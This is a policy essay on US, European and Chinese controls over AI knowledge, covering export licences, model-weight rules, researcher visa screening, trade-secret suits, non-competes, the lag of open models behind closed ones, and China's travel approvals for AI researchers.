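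An American who adjusted a machine in a Chinese plant needed a license even if the machine came from Japan and she brought no documents. Chip plants depend on such hands-on help because much of the skill of running the equipment is hard to put in writing. Within days of the license requirement, the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from the memory-chip maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

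The rule was hardest on people who had built careers at Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. They could apply for a license, change jobs or give up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC, had become a Chinese citizen again by 2025, though he may have had reasons other than the rule. In October 2023 the Bureau exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies.

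A similar rule for AI would forbid Americans to work on models for Chinese laboratories. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broader bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with certain Chinese organizations and ban all exports of AI technology to China.

### Controls on a model's weights

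In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added the weights of some AI models to the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered certain advanced closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could export weights to most destinations without a license.

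Publication removed the control on model weights, as it does for fundamental research. This was sensible, since downloaded weights are as hard to recall as a published method, but it meant the control would cover less each time somebody released a stronger open model.

The government never enforced the weights rule or the rest of the framework, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally withdrew the framework in November 2026. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework. Companies had until May 15 of that year to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is no longer on the list.

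### The order to cut off foreign users

The government was able to act against a particular model without that entry. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

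The Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security reports that the Department had often sent them to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, claimed that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Department lifted the order on June 30. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company agreed in return to look for security risks,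 report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models.

The order may have exceeded the Department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question probably does not release a model's technology, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, but the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. One customer sued on June 23.

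Rozenshtein thinks the law fits weights better, since they are the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it much harder for American companies to recruit abroad. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds that the order did not stop an American from querying the model and passing the answers to a foreigner.

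### What American law controls in late 2026

No entry on the control list covers AI training methods in general. In 2020 the Bureau temporarily added one narrow type of AI software, used to train neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Anyone may publish a new method for training language models, and foreigners may read it. A company's unpublished methods fall under the regulations but are not on the list, so the company can usually explain them to a Chinese employee without a license. The Department could change this quickly by sending another "is informed" letter or by using its power under a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technology.

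Since the weights rule, officials have gone back to controlling hardware. The November 2026 regulation requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," or roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. That is nearly a hundred times the tighter cap that Barnett considered, so Chinese companies can still rent enough for a great deal of algorithmic research.

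The bills closest to passing in early December 2026 also concern hardware. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of them, on chips and chipmaking machines, to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

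Apart from Hawley's bill, these proposals target chips, access and finished models rather than methods. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with new Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in regulating frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

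### A license to publish a bird flu paper

American export regulations exempt papers that their authors are free to publish. European law has a narrower exception, and a Dutch dispute showed that researchers can need an export license to publish their work.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu behaves similarly in ferrets and humans, so the work might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain, but it might also help someone create one. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. It dropped that recommendation in March 2012 for a revised version of the paper.

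The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send the paper to the American journal *Science*. H5N1 was on the European Union's control list, which also covered technology for producing the virus. Fouchier threatened to send the paper without permission, but he eventually applied under protest and received a license in April. *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

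Ron Fouchier's employer went to court to establish that he had never needed an export licence to publish his bird flu paper. European rules exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research," meaning work not mainly aimed at a specific practical goal. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that Fouchier had pursued a practical goal, since he wanted to know how the virus could become airborne, and that his paper contained more than what others had already published. An appeals court set the ruling aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

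The license delayed the paper only briefly, and the government never used its power to refuse. But the Haarlem court's reasoning would be alarming for AI researchers if other courts adopted it, because most papers on algorithms have a practical goal, such as making training faster or cheaper. Zhang and Sennrich wanted RMSNorm to save computing time, so a court could easily decide that their work was not basic research. They would have needed a license only if the control list had covered such methods, but European governments could add these methods to the list.

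The public-domain exemption does little to help authors, because a new result enters the public domain only when somebody publishes it, and an official who can refuse the license can prevent that. A U.S. court would probably treat such a refusal as a prior restraint, as judges did in the encryption cases.

### Keeping researchers out

Governments can also screen foreign researchers and bar some from joining a laboratory. Screening is easier to enforce than a rule about conversations, because an official checks each person once, before they arrive. It is also much cruder, because the official has to guess what the person might learn and whom they might later tell.

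President Trump's Proclamation 10043 of May 2020 bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or received funding from organizations that support China's "military-civil fusion," its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. The government has not published a full list of these organizations, so an applicant may not know that her university is on it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2020 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the Chinese students who begin graduate degrees in science and engineering in the United States.

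Britain vets many foreigners case by case under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires them to get a certificate before they study or do research in sensitive subjects, including AI. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies are exempt. The Guardian reported that the Foreign Office refused 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Refusals rose partly because the government extended the scheme to more technologies and to employed researchers.

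In 2025 the Dutch government proposed a law that would require screening for people who want access to sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes. It expected about 8,000 checks a year. Without the law, universities would have to investigate applicants themselves, with no access to intelligence files.

### Where AI researchers train, work and stay

The harm these measures do depends on how much a country's research relies on foreigners. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It treats the country where a researcher earned their first degree as their country of origin.

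| Share of leading AI researchers who | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| worked in China | 11% | 28% |

In 2022, 38% of the leading researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A strict rule against Chinese citizens could therefore affect the largest group, although deemed export rules do not apply to the many who have since become U.S. citizens or permanent residents. These figures come from one conference, which is an imperfect sample because leading companies publish less than they used to.

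Most of the Chinese researchers who reach the United States appear to stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tracked 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Excluding such researchers would deprive American laboratories of a great deal of work and would prevent only a few from taking what they had learned back to China.

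Those few could still matter because of their tacit knowledge, though DeepSeek does not seem to have depended heavily on people trained in America. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

Turning researchers away can also send work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that for each American skilled-worker visa multinational companies were refused, they hired about 0.4 additional people at their foreign offices, mostly in China, India and Canada. Her data covered skilled workers in general, so the figure for AI researchers may differ. If it is similar, a visa limit would move some of the research it was meant to protect to countries where American deemed export rules do not apply,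 and in some cases to China itself.

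## Company secrecy, non-compete clauses and trade-secret law

American export law does not restrict most AI training methods, but companies keep many of the newest ones secret. They enforce this secrecy through contracts and lawsuits, and prosecutors occasionally help. Company secrecy probably keeps more knowledge of AI algorithms from the public than any government does. It also gives some evidence of how long such knowledge stays secret when its owners have billions of dollars at stake.

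### How the leading laboratories stopped publishing

AI researchers long expected one another to publish papers and to post the code, and often the trained model, online. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane used 42 interviews with people in the field between 2019 and 2021 to study how this custom came under strain. He explains that nobody owns the ideas in a conference paper. The authors can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using their method. Publishing gives them status, and employers often look for papers at leading conferences when they hire. A company that wants secrecy therefore asks its researchers to give up publishing, which their careers have depended on.

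OpenAI broke with the custom in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, with about 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

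This "staged release" withheld the weights, but the paper made the method public. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. Shevlane concludes that staged release depends on coordination among researchers, much as Szilard's 1939 plan for fission papers did.

In 2020, OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights, though it published a long paper on how it had designed and trained the model. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's answer. This let OpenAI watch for misuse, change its rules or cut a customer off. It could do none of this once people had downloaded a model. Shevlane treats this interface as a new way to govern AI, but he also asks how deeply outside scientists can study a model they can only query.

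OpenAI stopped publishing key technical details of its models with GPT-4 in March 2023. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google DeepMind has also become more guarded. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made internal approval for papers harder to get and held back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Large AI developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 for openness about their models in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 the year before, although the academic researchers who compile the index had also changed some of the questions.

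Outsiders now struggle to establish basic facts about closed models. Epoch AI lists training compute estimates that it rates as likely to be right for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, two open-weight Chinese models released in December 2025, but none for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, which came out at about the same time. Meta described Llama 3 in enough detail for Barnett to use it in his catalog of innovations, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface. The leading companies still publish plenty of research on safety and on scientific uses of AI, but they have mostly stopped publishing full accounts of how they train their best models.

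### What the law forbids a departing engineer

Employees of these companies sign confidentiality agreements, promising not to reveal or misuse what they learn at work. The promise usually continues after they leave, and a company can sue anyone who breaks it. But the agreement binds only the person who signed it, and it cannot stop her from using her general skill. Much of the tacit knowledge that companies value is hard to separate from that skill. An engineer who knows that a promising idea failed in a large model can avoid it in her next job, and her former employer will probably never find out.

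Trade-secret law also applies to a competitor who knowingly acquires or uses stolen information, but only if the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 case in which a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using its public AI tool. The judge dismissed her claim because she had voluntarily shared the ideas with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential.

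The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a company use a method that it discovers independently or works out by taking apart a product it obtained lawfully. Under the act, a court may not stop someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows; it needs evidence that she is likely to misuse a secret.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI claimed that Li had copied confidential documents to a personal system three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. When he left, he signed a statement that he had returned or deleted everything. xAI called the statement false and said he had admitted the theft in writing. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the suit was still active in June 2026.

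A month after suing Li, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging recruits to steal trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI then added new claims about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

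In June Lin dismissed the case for good, writing that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). Her ruling leaves companies fairly free to learn from the people they interview, as long as they do not encourage anyone to reveal secrets.

A company with better evidence may get further. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over designs for consumer devices. It claims that OpenAI employees used a stolen Apple laptop and asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, but in October it agreed not to use the secrets in question after the judge signaled that he was likely to rule against it, as Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*. OpenAI countersued in November,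 saying that 400 people have joined it from Apple and that Apple's employment practices are meant to "trap" the rest, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing a trade secret can also be a crime. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train large models. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. That November he circulated a document that referred to experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it," according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

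In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft, but prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

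On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

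The sentence is short compared with the potential rewards, since some AI researchers have received offers worth more than $100 million over several years. The prosecution also depended on Google being able to trace the more than a thousand files Ding uploaded. Many leaks would leave no such record, for example if an engineer only memorized a formula.

### Non-competes and the Michigan experiment

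A non-compete clause avoids this problem of proof by forbidding an employee to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. The company has to show only where she works, not what she has revealed. This also makes the clause much harsher, because it keeps even employees who would reveal nothing out of their field.

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses against employees since 1872, and most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. English courts will enforce a clause that protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain and paid their salaries during that time. AI research moves so quickly that a researcher who spends a year at home returns with outdated knowledge.

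Economists struggle to measure the effects of non-competes because places that enforce them differ in many other ways from places that don't. Michigan provided an unusually good test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, when it replaced the state's antitrust laws. Employers had not lobbied for the change, so it was probably not a response to anything inventors were already doing.

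*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors as they changed employers. It compared the change in job moves in Michigan after 1985 with the change in ten states that still did not enforce non-competes. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that all the states shared. The study also adjusted for Michigan's dependence on the car industry.

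They found that enforcing non-compete clauses reduced inventors' mobility by about 8%. The effect was larger for inventors who worked in narrow technical fields or whose skills were useful mainly to their current employer. Many researchers who train frontier models are also narrow specialists, so the average may understate the effect on them.

An 8% reduction would do little to stop knowledge from spreading, since one well-informed person can be enough to carry a method to a competitor. The study is a limited guide to AI because it misses inventors who changed jobs and never patented again, and it measured people's movement but not what they took with them. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) later found that enforcement also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the most productive were especially likely to leave. If only one country imposed non-competes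 on AI researchers, it might likewise lose some of its best people to the places it was worried about.

### How long the secrets last

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI had previously measured a lag of three months and 7 points.

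These numbers are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap. The lag also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The newsletter Interconnects objects that such comparisons run every model with the same simple tools, although developers train their models to work with more complex ones.

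The lag is a poor measure of how long a method stays secret. A company may use a new method for months before releasing a model built with it, so its real head start can be longer than the lag. Open-weight developers often have fewer chips, and would trail for that reason even if they knew every method. Some also withhold the weights of certain models. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an interface in 2026.

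The lag also mixes several ways in which a follower can catch up, and they call for different remedies.

| How a follower catches up | What it gains | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or theft | Files, code or weights | Better security, prosecution |
| Hiring a competitor's staff | Judgment and remembered methods | Non-competes, trade-secret suits |
| Independent discovery | A method of its own | Very little that a company can do |
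| Training on a competitor's outputs | Some of the model's abilities, but not the method behind them | Monitoring and closing accounts |

Reasoning models show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and a paper on how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers.

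OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied doing so deliberately, but conceded that the web pages they had collected contained text from those models. OpenAI had also helped its competitors simply by announcing o1. It revealed that the kind of training behind o1 worked and that more of it improved results, which left competitors much less uncertain about what to try. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much each of these factors contributed to DeepSeek's progress.

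Training on a competitor's outputs has since caused a large dispute. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House has accused China of copying models this way on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. If such copying explains most of the lag, stricter contracts and publication rules would barely change it, because a company cannot sell access to a model without showing customers its answers.

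### Delay for followers, less scrutiny for leaders

Company secrecy is useful if it delays the spread of dangerous abilities by even a few months. When a closed model becomes good at finding flaws in software, a lag of six or seven months gives programmers time to repair many of them before anyone can download a model that does the same. A company that withholds its model's weights can also refuse dangerous requests. Secrecy about methods probably lengthens the delay, though nobody has separated its effect from the effect of scarce chips.

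Companies decide what to hide mainly by its commercial value, which doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A company has reason to hide a method that makes training 20% cheaper, or a result that embarrasses it, even if publishing it would be harmless. One Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

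Secrecy also seems to slow the leading companies least. They can each afford to repeat the others' experiments, they hire one another's engineers, and after Judge Lin's ruling they can ask those engineers about their past work with little fear of a lawsuit. Some research must still be wasted when several companies investigate the same dead end, so secrecy may slow progress at the frontier a little. University researchers don't have these ways around secrecy. Zhang and Sennrich could test RMSNorm on designs that resembled the best of their time, but researchers in their position today cannot know what the best designs are or check a company's claims about their safety.

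Employees could fill part of this gap by speaking publicly, but contracts have sometimes discouraged them. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the promise. American law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this protection doesn't cover reports of worrying experiments that are legal, as many are.

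Companies can hide a method from competitors and still show it to officials. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models are designed and trained, and to give that documentation on request to the EU's AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies keep much more secret this way than they would by publishing, but the arrangement relies on a small staff to notice problems that thousands of outside researchers might have found in an open paper.

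## China's travel approvals for AI researchers

Since 2026, China has reportedly required some leading AI researchers and executives to get official approval before they travel abroad. The government has never announced this requirement, and Bloomberg learned of it from people who asked for anonymity. The government has also published rules that let officials bar citizens from leaving if they break export law, but the approval requirement applies even to people who have broken no law.

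| Date | Measure | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Ban on two founders of the AI company Manus leaving China | Unnamed sources |
| April 27, 2026 | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Official notice |
| May 2026 | Approval requirement for some people at private AI companies | Unnamed sources |
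| July 31, 2026 | New exit and entry rules, in force from September 15 | Official text |
| Late September 2026 | Approval requirement for some of their spouses and children | Unnamed sources |
| October 16, 2026 | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official draft |

### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travelers would reveal how far Chinese companies had progressed, or that the American government would detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States in 2018. The advice was not binding. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their trips abroad, though they did not necessarily need permission.

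By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval to travel, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

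China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, which often keep their senior managers' passports. Such restrictions are unusual for people at private companies. In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), but it was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of everyone on the list.

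The restriction is much narrower than a general ban, since most people who work in AI in China can apparently travel as before, and those on the list can go if officials agree. But Bloomberg's sources did not explain which agency decides, what counts as a good reason for a trip, or whether people can appeal a refusal. An engineer who wants to attend a conference abroad therefore has little idea how to get approval, and may not ask.

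### The founders of Manus

The best-documented case of Chinese officials stopping AI developers from leaving the country began before Bloomberg reported the approval list. It involved Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Its founders started it in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese law on exports, technology transfers and overseas investment.

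In March, according to the Financial Times, China's main economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Both were based in Singapore, so the ban kept them from going home. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* reports that neither had been charged and that they could travel freely inside China. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* notes that Reuters could not immediately confirm the story.

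The order to cancel the sale, by contrast, was public. On April 27 the planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to "withdraw the acquisition transaction." Its one-line statement, quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), did not mention the founders. This was probably the first publicly reported case in which China blocked a foreign purchase of an AI company under its 2021 security review rules, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026).

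Manus announced on August 11 that it would soon be independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Within a week, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban on Manus's founders once the company had canceled its sale to Meta, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). By October 8, founder Xiao Hong was free to leave China and Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

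The timing suggests that officials used the ban mainly as leverage to undo the sale. By the time they imposed it on the founders, Meta had owned Manus for nearly three months and the core team was already in Singapore, so the ban could not have kept much knowledge from Meta.

### What the September rules allow

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, State Council Order 841, whose official aims include protecting travelers' rights and national security (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026)). Much of it concerns travel warnings, foreign visitors and visa agencies. Article 4 lists three reasons for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives them in Chinese and English.

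| Reason | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for passport fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A national government department or a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
| Violating export control, technology trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national department | None stated |

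The third reason matters most for AI and has the fewest limits. It sets no maximum term and, unlike the passport fraud provision, does not require a court or agency to have punished the person first. The same officials could apparently decide both that an engineer broke the rules and that she must stay in China.

Lawyers disagree about how broad this power is. Song and Guan (2026), in an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that it applies only if someone has actually violated a regulation, and that officials may not stop a person merely because of her occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese research center on export controls, takes a wider view in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It thinks Article 4 provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Xiao, even without a breach of export law, if there is a risk to national security. The text favors Song and Guan's reading because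 it requires a violation, but the words "or other regulations" give officials considerable discretion.

China's 2012 law on exit and entry already gave national departments a broader power to stop citizens who may endanger national security and interests from leaving the country. Order 841 describes one use of that power in more detail and adds a procedure. Under Article 6 of the order, officials must tell the person in writing why they have barred her, on what legal basis, and how she can challenge the decision, unless notice "could affect national security." Because officials use these bans to protect technological security, they could invoke that exception often, and an engineer might first learn of her ban at the airport.

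The regulation gives no clear authority for the approval list. Song and Guan write that it creates no new system of exit approvals, and Article 4 does not cover a child who has broken no rule. The list may therefore rest on the 2012 law or work partly through employers. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Song and Guan, discussing public officials, distinguish an employer's internal passport rules from a formal ban that border officers enforce, but the practical difference is small for an engineer without her passport.

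Further export controls could widen the reach of Article 4. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, including the weights and source code of some large models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict core technology for models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's top ten. It exempts public research and open-source technology. If the draft takes effect, an engineer who took unpublished training code for such a model to a foreign employer without a license could face an exit ban as well as the usual penalties.

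RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry accepted comments on the draft until November 15. A temporary requirement to register exports of these technologies took effect immediately. The requirement also covers deals that would put a Chinese technology owner under foreign control, so a company that follows Manus into such a deal will have to tell the government beforehand.

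By early December 2026, no officials were publicly known to have used Article 4 against an AI researcher. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Such cases may be slow to appear, because officials can withhold the reasons for a ban and people who hope to get their passports back have good reason not to talk to journalists.

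### Beijing's reasons

China's government has publicly defended only the measures it has announced. In an official question-and-answer, reproduced in Zhitongcaijing's *What regulations are in place to regulate the exit management* (2026), officials said some people leave China and then illegally transfer technology abroad, endangering the country's industry. Asia Times (2026) interprets the exit regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking what they know.

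Beijing has practical reasons to restrict AI researchers' travel. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China depends heavily on the skill of the people who use them. American companies can offer those people very high salaries. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society that with pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, it was "hardly surprising" that China wanted to stop talent from leaving. China could also lose a whole team at once, as it nearly did when Manus moved to Singapore and then sold itself to an American company.

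The United States also treats its citizens' skills as a security matter, requiring them to get a license before they help certain Chinese chip plants. China could argue that its approval list is milder than the alternatives because it affects a limited number of people and lets them travel with permission. The list also leaves Chinese companies free to publish papers and release open-weight models, which attract users around the world. Censoring those papers would affect far more researchers.

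In October the commerce ministry added a safety argument. A spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious organizations might misuse advanced AI to attack critical infrastructure, and that export controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry was defending its draft export list, but the argument could also apply to people, because if a model's weights are too dangerous to send abroad, an engineer who can reproduce them could be dangerous too.

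China therefore has reason to worry about some departures, but that does not explain why a particular researcher should need permission to visit her sister in Toronto, let alone why her teenage son should need it.

### What the approvals may cost China

Bloomberg warned in May that the policy could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Because officials list people for the importance of their work, engineers who want international careers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving before their work becomes important. For example, a gifted student in Beijing might take a doctoral place in Zurich instead of a job at DeepSeek, and the government would lose her before it had any reason to list her.

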